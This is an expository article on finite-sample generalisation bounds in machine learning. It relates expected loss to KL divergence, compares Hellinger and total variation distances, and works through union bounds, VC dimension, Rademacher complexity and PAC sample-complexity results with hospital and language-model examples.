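# Finite-sample generalisation bounds: measuring and bounding a learned model's error by expected loss and by divergence

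## The learning problem and two ways to measure its error

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a predictor learned from examples will perform on new ones. The theory took shape around 1970 with the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A learner sees $n$ examples and picks one predictor from a set of candidates, and the bound limits how far that predictor can be from the truth, or from the best candidate in the set. A finite-sample bound holds for the actual value of $n$, whereas much of classical statistics describes only the limit as $n$ goes to infinity.

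Two measures of a learned model's error are in common use. One is expected loss, the average penalty the model will incur on new data. The other is a divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. For the loss function used to train most language models, the two measures differ only by a constant that does not depend on the learner.

### Expected loss and training loss

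Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. The input $X$ is a patient's record, and the answer $Y$ is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. For a language model, $X$ is the text so far and $Y$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The standard theory assumes that the training data $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and that new cases come from the same distribution. The results below therefore give no guarantee if the hospital's patients change after the training data are collected.

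A hypothesis $h$ is a candidate predictor, and the hypothesis class $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidates from which the learner may choose: all linear rules, say, or all settings of the weights of one neural network. A loss $\ell(h(X),Y)$ puts a price on each prediction. Zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; squared loss charges $(h(X)-Y)^2$. The expected loss of $h$, also known as its risk, is the average over new data, and the empirical loss is the average over the training examples:

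$$L(h)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(h(X),Y)],\qquad \hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(X_i),Y_i).$$

The learner can compute $\hat L$ but has to estimate $L$. For the chosen hypothesis $\hat h$, the difference $L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)$ is the generalisation gap. Excess risk is the expected loss of $\hat h$ minus the lowest expected loss attainable, which can mean the lowest in the class or the lowest by any predictor, so the term needs one of these qualifiers. A small gap does not imply a small excess risk. For example, a rule that ignores the record and always answers "no" has almost no gap, because its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, but its excess risk may still be large.

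If someone fixes a hypothesis before looking at the data, its empirical loss is an ordinary sample average, correct on average and with a typical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Choosing the hypothesis with the same data spoils this. Suppose $\hat h$ is the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, and let $h^\circ$ be the member of the class with the lowest expected loss. On every possible sample $\hat L(\hat h)\le\hat L(h^\circ)$, because $\hat h$ is the minimiser. Averaging over samples gives

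$$\mathbb E\,\hat L(\hat h)\;\le\; L(h^\circ)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,L(\hat h).$$

The selected model's training loss is, on average, below the lowest expected loss of any model in the class, and its own expected loss is above that minimum.

The selected hypothesis can have a training loss far below its expected loss. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the class holds 1,000 hypotheses that each guess at random. Every hypothesis has expected loss 0.5, but with 100 training examples, the best of them will get about 66 right, for a training loss near 0.34. Selection alone produces this gap of 0.16, and testing the chosen hypothesis on new examples would reveal it. Without new examples, a bound has to allow for every hypothesis that might have been selected by luck. The simplest way is the union bound, which adds up each hypothesis's chance of having a misleadingly low training loss.

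### Log loss and KL divergence

Many predictors output probabilities instead of a single answer. Here $p(\cdot|x)$ is the true distribution of $Y$ given $X=x$, and $q(\cdot|x)$ is the model's. The log loss is $-\ln q(Y|X)$, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, and its average is called the cross-entropy. A probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The hypothesis with the lowest empirical log loss is the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE). Maximum likelihood is the most popular method for fitting a probability model.

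The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, compares two distributions by the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\mathbb E_{Y\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right].$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is infinite if $q$ assigns probability zero to an outcome that can happen. It is also asymmetric, and here the true distribution is the first argument.

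Given that definition, the link to expected loss takes two lines. Subtract the expected log loss of the truth from that of the model, then average over $Y$ before averaging over $X$:

$$\mathbb E[-\ln q(Y|X)]-\mathbb E[-\ln p(Y|X)]=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{p(Y|X)}{q(Y|X)}\right]$$
$$=\mathbb E_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot|X)\,\|\,q(\cdot|X))\big].$$

The excess log loss over the best possible predictor therefore exactly equals the average KL divergence, whether or not the class contains the true conditional distribution. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021) aim to make this average small in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*. They stress that the learner does not need to estimate the distribution of the inputs. That distribution only sets the weights in the average, so errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones, and predictions for inputs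 that never occur have no effect.

Moving one term across turns the identity into the form that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use for next-token prediction:

$$\text{expected log loss of } q = H(Y|X)+\mathbb E_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

The first term, the conditional entropy, is the expected log loss of the true conditional distribution, and it is a floor on the loss of any model that uses the same input. If a patient with a given record returns with probability 0.3, even a forecaster who states exactly 0.3 has an average log loss of 0.611 nats. More data and larger models do not lower the floor, but a richer input $X$ can. For example, adding a blood test to the record might separate patients who looked alike without it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor into a part that extra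 context can remove and a part that it cannot.

Squared loss has the same structure. Let $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[Y|X=x]$ be the regression function, the true average answer at each input. Write $f(X)-Y$ as $(f(X)-f^*(X))+(f^*(X)-Y)$ and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero, because at each input $f^*(X)-Y$ does, and what remains is

$$\mathbb E(f(X)-Y)^2=\mathbb E\,(f^*(X)-Y)^2+\mathbb E\,(f(X)-f^*(X))^2.$$

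The floor is now the noise variance, and the excess is the squared distance to the regression function. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists these as the entropy and the divergence of squared error. For a yes-or-no answer with true probability $p$ and forecast $f$, the formula becomes $p(1-p)+(p-f)^2$. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives this formula for the Brier score, which is squared loss applied to a probability.

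Both losses are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that every such rule splits into an entropy and a divergence. They also prove that a loss has the true conditional distribution as its unique minimiser in every problem only if it is strictly proper. Zero-one loss is not strictly proper, because any predicted probability on the same side of one half as the true probability gets the same score as the true probability.

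Proper scoring rules agree on the perfect forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two of them can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has true probability 0.01, and one model gives it a probability of one in a billion while another gives it 0.1. The first model has the smaller squared distance from the truth (0.0001 against 0.0081) but the larger KL divergence (0.151 against 0.071), because log loss is very large when an event happens that the model treated as almost impossible. A model with a small error bound under one measure may therefore have a large error under the other.

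### Why one can measure cross-entropy but not KL

Estimating a fixed model's expected log loss is easy. Average $-\ln q(Y|X)$ over fresh examples. If the model never gives an outcome a probability below $e^{-F}$, then no single loss exceeds $F$, and McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard interval: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average over $N$ examples lies within

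$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true cross-entropy. For $F=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million examples, the margin is 0.014 nats. They add that a language model satisfies the condition if it ultimately falls back on a uniform distribution over characters.

KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution, which depends on probabilities nobody knows. For discrete answers this entropy is never negative, so KL is at most the cross-entropy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *The Coverage Principle* that, for language models, KL can't be estimated in general, so people use cross-entropy as an upper bound they can estimate.

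Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the obstacle. In the first, every patient returns with probability 0.3. In the second, each possible record has a fixed answer, and "returns" was assigned in advance to a random 30 per cent of the records. If no two patients share a record, the training sets from the two hospitals look the same, with about 30 per cent of the records labelled one in no visible pattern. A model that always predicts a probability of 0.4 has a cross-entropy of 0.632 at both hospitals. At the first, the floor is 0.611 and the KL is 0.0216. At the second, the floor is zero, so the KL is the full 0.632. The two KL values differ by a factor of almost thirty, but we cannot tell from a sample of any size which one applies.

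Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. She considers procedures that output an interval for the true probability at a new input. For every possible distribution, the interval must contain that probability at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. When single inputs have probability zero, so that they never repeat, such an interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time. The intervals therefore stay long however large $n$ becomes. If the true probability is 0.3 everywhere, her formula gives an average length of at least 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.

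Repeated inputs make it possible for the intervals to shrink. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that, with $n$ samples, the intervals may shrink if the effective number of distinct inputs is far below $n^2$, but cannot if it is far above. The square arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Among $n$ draws from $M$ equally likely values there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so repeats begin to appear once $n^2$ reaches the order of $M$. With ten thousand patients, the intervals may therefore shrink only if there are at most about a hundred million kinds of record.

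Certifying that KL is small is also harder for long outputs. It requires certifying that the entropy floor is high, and McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on that. If a lower bound on entropy is valid for all distributions and uses only how often values recur in a sample of $N$ examples, it can hardly ever exceed $\ln(2kN^2)$, where a larger constant $k$ makes exceptions rarer. With a million examples and $k=100$, the limit is 33 nats. If a model's cross-entropy on whole news articles were 1,000 nats, such a bound could certify at most about 33 of them as entropy, and the other 967 might all be divergence. The proof replaces the rare part of the true distribution with a uniform distribution over a finite set, large enough that a sample would seldom contain a repeat from it. Samples from the original and modified distributions then look alike, even though the entropies differ.

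People who need a number for the floor therefore extrapolate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit the log loss of 77 public language models and 98 small character-level ones as a constant plus a power of model size. They estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. For a model that scores 0.40, the implied KL is between 0.066 and 0.140. The choice of formula can change the estimated floor even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to its experiments with code models, and gets a floor of 0.2193 from the one with an explicit constant and 0.0000008 from the one without.

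The same paper argues that a floor near zero is plausible because a prefix of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a corpus, so the corpus almost always contains only one next token for it. This is true of the corpus, but it doesn't show that the process that writes new code has only one possible next token. As in the example of the two hospitals, programmers could be evenly split between two continuations of a prefix, and a corpus in which the prefix occurs once would contain only one of them.

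Two models of the same data can still be compared. The floor is the same for both, so the difference between their cross-entropies equals the difference between their divergences, and one can measure it as precisely as one likes. Chen and colleagues note that one can also compute KL directly when the "truth" is a teacher network whose probabilities are available. Finally, a theorem may guarantee a small KL under assumptions about the truth, even where no measurement could confirm it. Many of the bounds on divergence are of this sort, and they are guaranteed only when their assumptions hold.

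### Hellinger distance, total variation and the inequalities between them

KL is the natural unit for log loss, but it is awkward to control because a single neglected event can make it infinite. Two other measures stay between 0 and 1. The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of densities, and total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

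$$H^2(p,q)=\tfrac12\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_A|p(A)-q(A)|.$$

For discrete outcomes, the integral is a sum. Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which doubles $H^2$ and changes the constants in every inequality below. For conditional distributions, we compute each measure at each input and then average over $X$.

Return to the patient whose true probability of coming back is 0.3, with a model that states 0.4. All the measures so far apply:

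| Measure of error | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence (excess log loss) | 0.0216 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0055 |
| Total variation distance | 0.1 |
| Excess squared loss | 0.01 |
| Excess classification error | 0 |

The last line is zero because 0.3 and 0.4 both round to "no", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time whichever probability is used. The 0.1 error in the probability makes no difference to someone who acts only on the more likely answer.

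Three inequalities carry most of the traffic between these units. The first is $2H^2\le\mathrm{KL}$. It follows from $\ln x\le x-1$ with $x=\sqrt{q/p}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=-2\,\mathbb E_p\ln\sqrt{q/p}\;\ge\;2\,\mathbb E_p\big[1-\sqrt{q/p}\,\big]\ge 2H^2(p,q).$$

In the example, this gives $0.0110\le0.0216$. The second is Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL}\ge2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, which gives $0.0200\le0.0216$, nearly an equality. It also holds for averages over inputs, so if the average KL is $\varepsilon$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small average total variation this way requires a much smaller average KL. For a guarantee of at most 0.01, the average KL must be at most 0.0002.

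Going the other way, from a small Hellinger distance to a small KL, fails in general. Take again the event of true probability 0.01 to which a model gives one chance in a billion. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.0050, slightly less than in the patient example, while KL is 0.151, seven times as large. Lower the model's probability towards zero and KL grows without limit, while $H^2$ barely moves. A conversion has to include the size of the density ratio $p/q$, and the third inequality does so. Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, state it with an explicit constant. If $W$ is the largest value that $p(y)/q(y)$ takes at any outcome $y$, then

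$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le c\,\max\{1,\ln W\}\,H^2(p,q),\qquad c=2\,(\sqrt e-1)^{-2}.$$

The constant $c$ is about 4.75. For the patient, the bound is 0.026 and the true value is 0.0216. For the rare event, the largest ratio is ten million, and its natural logarithm is 16.1. The bound there is 0.38 and the true value is 0.151.

The logarithm comes from comparing the two divergences pointwise. Let $r=p/q$. Then KL is the average under $q$ of $r\ln r-r+1$, and $2H^2$ is the average under $q$ of $(\sqrt r-1)^2$. For large $r$ the first expression grows like $r\ln r$ and the second like $r$, so their quotient grows like $\ln r$. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) derives its version of the inequality from this comparison. Because the growth is only logarithmic, a model that gives every outcome at least a millionth of its true probability adds a factor of at most 13.8 on top of the constant.

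A finite largest ratio is still a strong demand. Even two bell curves with the same width and slightly different centres violate it, because their ratio grows without limit in the tails. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, found the exact condition under which KL is at most a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. With the factor of one half restored, his bound is

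$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le 6H^2(p,q)+\mathbb E_p\Big[\ln\frac pq\;\mathbf 1\{p/q>4\}\Big].$$

The last term includes the log ratio only where the model underestimates the truth by more than a factor of four, though the threshold could be any other fixed number above 1. Kaji shows that KL is always at least a third of this term. So KL is of order $H^2$ exactly when this term is at most of order $H^2$. The ratio can be unbounded, as long as the regions where it is large have little probability under the truth.

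### Approximation error and estimation error

A learner can fail because the class contains nothing good, or because it picked the wrong member. With $h^\circ$ again the best hypothesis in the class and $h^*$ the best predictor of any kind, the excess risk over $h^*$ is

$$L(\hat h)-L(h^*)=\underbrace{L(h^\circ)-L(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat h)-L(h^\circ)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

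Suppose that half of the hospital's patients return with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.5, and that each patient's group can be identified from the record, but the class contains only constant forecasts. The best constant under log loss is the overall rate, 0.3, and its average KL from the truth is 0.1017. A learner with limited data chooses 0.4 and has an average KL of 0.1234. The difference is 0.0216, the same number as before, since $\mathrm{KL}(0.3\|0.4)$ is the excess expected log loss of a constant forecast of 0.4 over the best constant. Data from more patients can remove this difference, but reducing the 0.1017 requires a richer class that uses the record.

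Enlarging the class usually lowers approximation error but makes estimation harder, because more hypotheses can fit the sample well by chance. For a finite class, the relevant size is the number of members. For an infinite class, a common substitute is the covering number, which is the smallest number of hypotheses such that every member of the class is within a given distance of at least one of them. The distances used include Hellinger distance and total variation.

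Most theorems include an assumption about the approximation error. A class is well-specified if it contains the true conditional distribution, which makes the approximation error under log loss zero, and misspecified otherwise. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a well-specified class throughout. In classification, the realisable case assumes that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors; agnostic results do not. A proper estimator must return a member of the class, while an improper one may return something outside it, such as a mixture of several members. An improper estimator can therefore have lower expected loss than $h^\circ$, in which case its "estimation error" is negative.

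The training data give little direct evidence of approximation error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this point about ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to gauge uncertainty. If the models all come from one family, an error they share produces no disagreement. Their analysis splits the average member's excess log loss into the part that disappears when the members' predictions are pooled and the part that remains. In the public model families they studied, the first part falls as a power of model size, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.20, and the second falls faster, with exponents between 0.24 and 0.33. The remaining part does not measure approximation error alone, because members can also share mistakes that come from the data. The figures for the remaining part also depend on the uncertain floor, unlike those for the first part.

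### What "with probability $1-\delta$" means

The typical finite-sample statement has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$", where $\varepsilon$ is a formula in $n$, $\delta$ and some measure of the class. A result that Compton and colleagues use as a building block shows all the parts. Let there be $M$ candidate densities, no two of which differ anywhere by more than a factor $e^m$. Then there is an estimator $\hat p$, a kind of mixture of the candidates, such that for any true density $p^*$ and any $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

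$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\hat p)\le\min_j\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_j)+\frac{2\ln M+4.49\,(m+1)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, $m=2$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.0054. The minimum over $j$ is the approximation error, and the fraction bounds the estimation error. The theorem gives no value for the approximation error, which may be impossible to measure for the reasons above.

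The probability refers to the draw of the training data. If many hospitals each collected 10,000 records from the same source and ran the same estimator, at most 5 per cent of them would end up with a divergence above the limit. No hospital can tell whether it is one of them. Greater confidence raises the limit only slightly, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. Lowering the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises the last term from 0.0054 to 0.0138. Some theorems limit only the average error over training sets. Markov's inequality turns such a limit into one that holds with probability $1-\delta$, but multiplies it by $1/\delta$, so an average of 0.001 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.02 with 95 per cent probability.

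A true bound is still useless if it is no lower than the error of random guessing, and it is then called vacuous. Random guessing gives an error rate of one half for two equally likely labels, and a log loss of 10.8 nats per token for a vocabulary of 50,000.

An asymptotic statement such as "the error tends to zero as $n$ grows" fixes the true distribution first and then lets $n$ grow, so the sample size needed for a small error may depend on the unknown distribution. A finite-sample bound fixes $n$ first and must then hold for every distribution that its assumptions allow. For example, any fixed event of positive probability will occur in a long enough sample. But for every $n$ there are events of probability $1/n$, and when $n$ is large, a sample of size $n$ misses such an event more than a third of the time.

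Two results can seem to conflict only because the sample size and the distribution are fixed in different orders. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that, whatever the sample size, no method can in general estimate relative entropy, another name for KL, accurately from samples. This seemed to contradict published results on the closely related mutual information, which promised an accurate estimate from enough data. The paper resolves the conflict by pointing out that the amount of data those results require depends on the true distribution.

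## Bounding expected loss by the size of the class

The oldest finite-sample bounds on the generalisation gap grow with the size of the hypothesis class. They hold for every distribution if the loss is between 0 and 1. They all start from the same inequality about averages, and the main difficulty is defining "size" for a class with infinitely many members.

### From one hypothesis to a finite class

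Take a hypothesis $h$ that someone fixed before looking at the data. Its $n$ losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $L(h)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average is unlikely to be far from this mean:

$$\Pr[\hat L(h)\ge L(h)+\varepsilon]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},\qquad \Pr[\hat L(h)\le L(h)-\varepsilon]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Schapire and Li (2019), in *COS 511*, lecture notes from a Princeton course, give a short proof. Write $p$ for $L(h)$ and pick any $\lambda>0$. The event $\hat L\ge p+\varepsilon$ is the same as $e^{\lambda n\hat L}\ge e^{\lambda n(p+\varepsilon)}$, and by Markov's inequality its probability is at most $e^{-\lambda n(p+\varepsilon)}\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda n\hat L}$. Independence turns the expectation into a product of $n$ factors. Each factor is at most $1-p+pe^\lambda$, because between 0 and 1 the curve $e^{\lambda x}$ lies below the straight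 line joining its ends. The best choice of $\lambda$ then gives

$$\Pr[\hat L\ge p+\varepsilon]\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(p+\varepsilon\|p)},$$

where the divergence is between two coins with those probabilities of heads. The total variation distance between the coins is $\varepsilon$, so Pinsker's inequality makes the divergence at least $2\varepsilon^2$, and Hoeffding's inequality follows. Even a bound on expected loss thus begins with a KL divergence.

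The probability that a fixed hypothesis's training loss differs from its expected loss by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the training loss is within 0.0136 of the expected loss with probability at least 0.95.

Now let the learner choose among $N$ hypotheses after seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the winner, but it applies to each candidate separately, and the union bound adds up the $N$ chances of failure. The total is at most $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

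$$|L(h)-\hat L(h)|\le\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A guarantee that covers the whole class at once is called uniform convergence, and it covers the selected hypothesis no matter how the learner selected it. The number of hypotheses enters the limit only through its logarithm. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.0230 for 1,000 hypotheses and 0.0296 for a million. For the 1,000 random guessers with 100 coin-flip labels, the formula gives 0.23, while the typical gap was 0.16.

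Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule that returns the hypothesis $\hat h$ with the lowest training loss. Uniform convergence shows that it does nearly as well as the best member of the class, $h^\circ$, as Schapire and Li derive in one line:

$$L(\hat h)\le\hat L(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le\hat L(h^\circ)+\varepsilon\le L(h^\circ)+2\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the excess risk over the best of the 1,000 is at most 0.046.

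Models with real-valued parameters form an infinite class, but a computer stores each parameter in finitely many bits. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of course notes on deep learning, suggests rounding every parameter to 8 bits. A model with $k$ parameters is then one of $256^k$ hypotheses, so $\ln N$ is about $5.5k$. For 1,000 parameters, a million examples give a limit of 0.053, but 10,000 examples give 0.53, which is vacuous. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so this method gives no useful bound for networks with more parameters than examples.

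The same notes also treat unrounded parameters, using a cover. Suppose that the parameter vectors lie in a ball of radius 1 in $k$ dimensions, and that moving a vector by $\rho$ changes no loss by more than $\gamma$. Choose centres in the ball, each more than $\rho$ from all earlier ones, until every vector in the ball is within $\rho$ of a centre. Balls of radius $\rho/2$ around the centres do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\rho/2$, so comparing volumes gives at most $(1+2/\rho)^k$ centres. The union bound over the centres then extends to every other hypothesis, with at most $2\gamma$ added to the bound.

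### Shattering and the VC dimension

Counting parameter settings exaggerates the size of a class, because many settings make identical predictions on any given sample and so have the same zero-one loss on it. For example, the rule "the patient returns if older than $t$" allows infinitely many values of $t$, but on $n$ patients of different ages, these produce only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible patterns of predictions.

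A class shatters a set of $k$ points if it produces all $2^k$ patterns on them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size $d$ of the largest set that the class shatters. The age thresholds have dimension 1, since no threshold gives "yes" for a younger patient and "no" for an older one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have dimension 4, and linear rules with $k$ inputs and a constant term have dimension $k+1$. The dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Rules that predict by the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ have one parameter, $\omega$, but shatter sets of every size.

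The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns that a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce on $n\ge d$ points:

$$\text{number of patterns}\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom ni\;\le\;\Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big)^d.$$

For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the right-hand side is about $10^{34}$, whereas $2^{10{,}000}$ has more than 3,000 digits. The count can double with each new point up to $d$ points, but beyond that it grows only like a power of $n$.

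The lemma follows from the fact that any $P$ different patterns on $n$ points shatter at least $P$ different subsets of those points, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on $n$. The last point splits the patterns into two groups, those that label it 0 and those that label it 1. By the induction hypothesis, each group shatters at least as many subsets of the other points as it has patterns. If only one group shatters a subset, the full collection shatters it too. If both groups shatter a subset $A$, the full collection shatters both $A$ and $A$ together with the last point. The full collection therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two groups' counts added together, which is at least $P$. A class of VC dimension $d$ shatters no subset with more than $d$ points, so $P$ is at most the number of subsets with $d$ or fewer points, $\sum_{i\le d}\binom ni$.

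### Symmetrisation and Rademacher complexity

The union bound needs a list of candidates that is fixed before the data arrive, but the list of patterns depends on which points the sample contains. Symmetrisation gets round this. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples from the same distribution, with losses $\ell_i'(h)$ alongside the original $\ell_i(h)$. The expected loss $L(h)$ is the average of the second sample's mean loss, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no bigger than the largest difference between the two samples. Example $i$ of one sample is interchangeable with example $i$ of the other. One can therefore toss a fair coin for each $i$, with result $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and swap the pair or leave it alone without changing the distribution:

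$$\mathbb E\sup_h\,(L(h)-\hat L(h))\le\mathbb E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i(\ell_i'(h)-\ell_i(h))\le2\,\mathbb E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\ell_i(h).$$

The last expectation is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how closely some member of the class can match random signs on a typical sample. *Basics of generalization theory* defines a version directly from the two samples and gives the intuition that the complexity is large if some hypothesis achieves low loss even after the labels of a random half of the data are flipped. Large neural networks can do this, so the bound is useless for them.

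Once the points are fixed, the coin tosses are independent of them, and only finitely many patterns matter. Among $P$ fixed lists of $n$ signs, the best match with random signs has an expected average product of at most $\sqrt{2\ln P/n}$. For zero-one loss the factor of 2 cancels, because a loss of 0 or 1 is one half plus or minus one half. Adding a term for the confidence parameter, which is small because replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

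$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every }h.$$

With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the two terms add up to 0.138 for 10,000 examples and 0.017 for a million. Chaining, an argument that uses covers at many scales, removes the $\ln(en/d)$ factor and bounds the gap at order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Rademacher complexity can stay small where the VC dimension is huge. Consider linear scores $w\cdot x$ with the length of $w$ at most $B$ and the length of every input at most $R$. The vector $w$ that best matches the signs points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so the complexity of the scores is $B/n$ times the expected length of that sum. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le nR^2$. Hence

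$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of inputs in each record. To turn it into a bound on classification error, we can use a loss that is 1 if the score has the wrong sign, 0 if it has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and linear in between. The slope of this loss is at most 1, so its complexity is no larger than that of the scores. With $B=10$, $R=1$ and 10,000 examples, the error rate on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most 0.212 with 95 per cent confidence.

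Uniform convergence is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. *Basics of generalization theory* recounts an example by Nagarajan and Kolter, in which gradient descent fits a linear classifier to inputs with a few informative coordinates and a great many random ones. The classifier does well on new data. But for each training sample, there is a second, equally likely sample that the algorithm could have been trained on instead. The resulting classifier would also do well on new data, but it would misclassify the first sample. A bound that holds for every classifier the algorithm might return must therefore be large.

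### How many examples are necessary

Solving a bound for $n$ gives a number of examples that is enough to keep excess risk over the best hypothesis in the class to at most $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 hypotheses, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the union-bound argument gives about 212,000. In the realisable case 991 are enough, because a hypothesis with expected loss above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

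For classes of VC dimension $d$ the contrast is the same. Learning theorists call this setting probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Up to constant factors, the numbers are:

| Case | Sufficient for ERM | Necessary for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | $\dfrac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$ | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$ |
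| Agnostic | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |

"Necessary" means that any learner using fewer examples fails on some distribution. In the realisable case, the hard distributions put nearly all the probability on one point of a shattered set and spread the rest, a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, over the other $d-1$ points. A learner has to guess on the rare points it has not seen. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) lists the classical lower bounds as $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ and $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln(1/\delta)$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the larger of the two is 456. For the same values, an explicit version of the classical upper bound, used in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026), gives about 59,500 examples.

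In the hard distributions for the agnostic case, the label of each shattered point is the toss of a slightly biased coin, and the learner has to find out which way each coin is biased. The KL divergence between coins with probabilities $\frac12+\varepsilon$ and $\frac12-\varepsilon$ is about $8\varepsilon^2$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, and halving the target error quadruples the sample size needed.

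Label noise is not the only reason a learner may need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study the case without noise, in which every input has one fixed label but the labelling rule may lie outside the class. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its hypotheses disagree. If $K$ is finite, they prove that on the order of $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ examples suffice for fixed $d$ and $\delta$, ignoring logarithms, where the previous bound was $K/\varepsilon$. Their learner combines ERM with memorisation of the labels it has seen. If $K$ is infinite, as it is for linear rules on real-valued inputs, the number needed is again on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it is with noisy labels.

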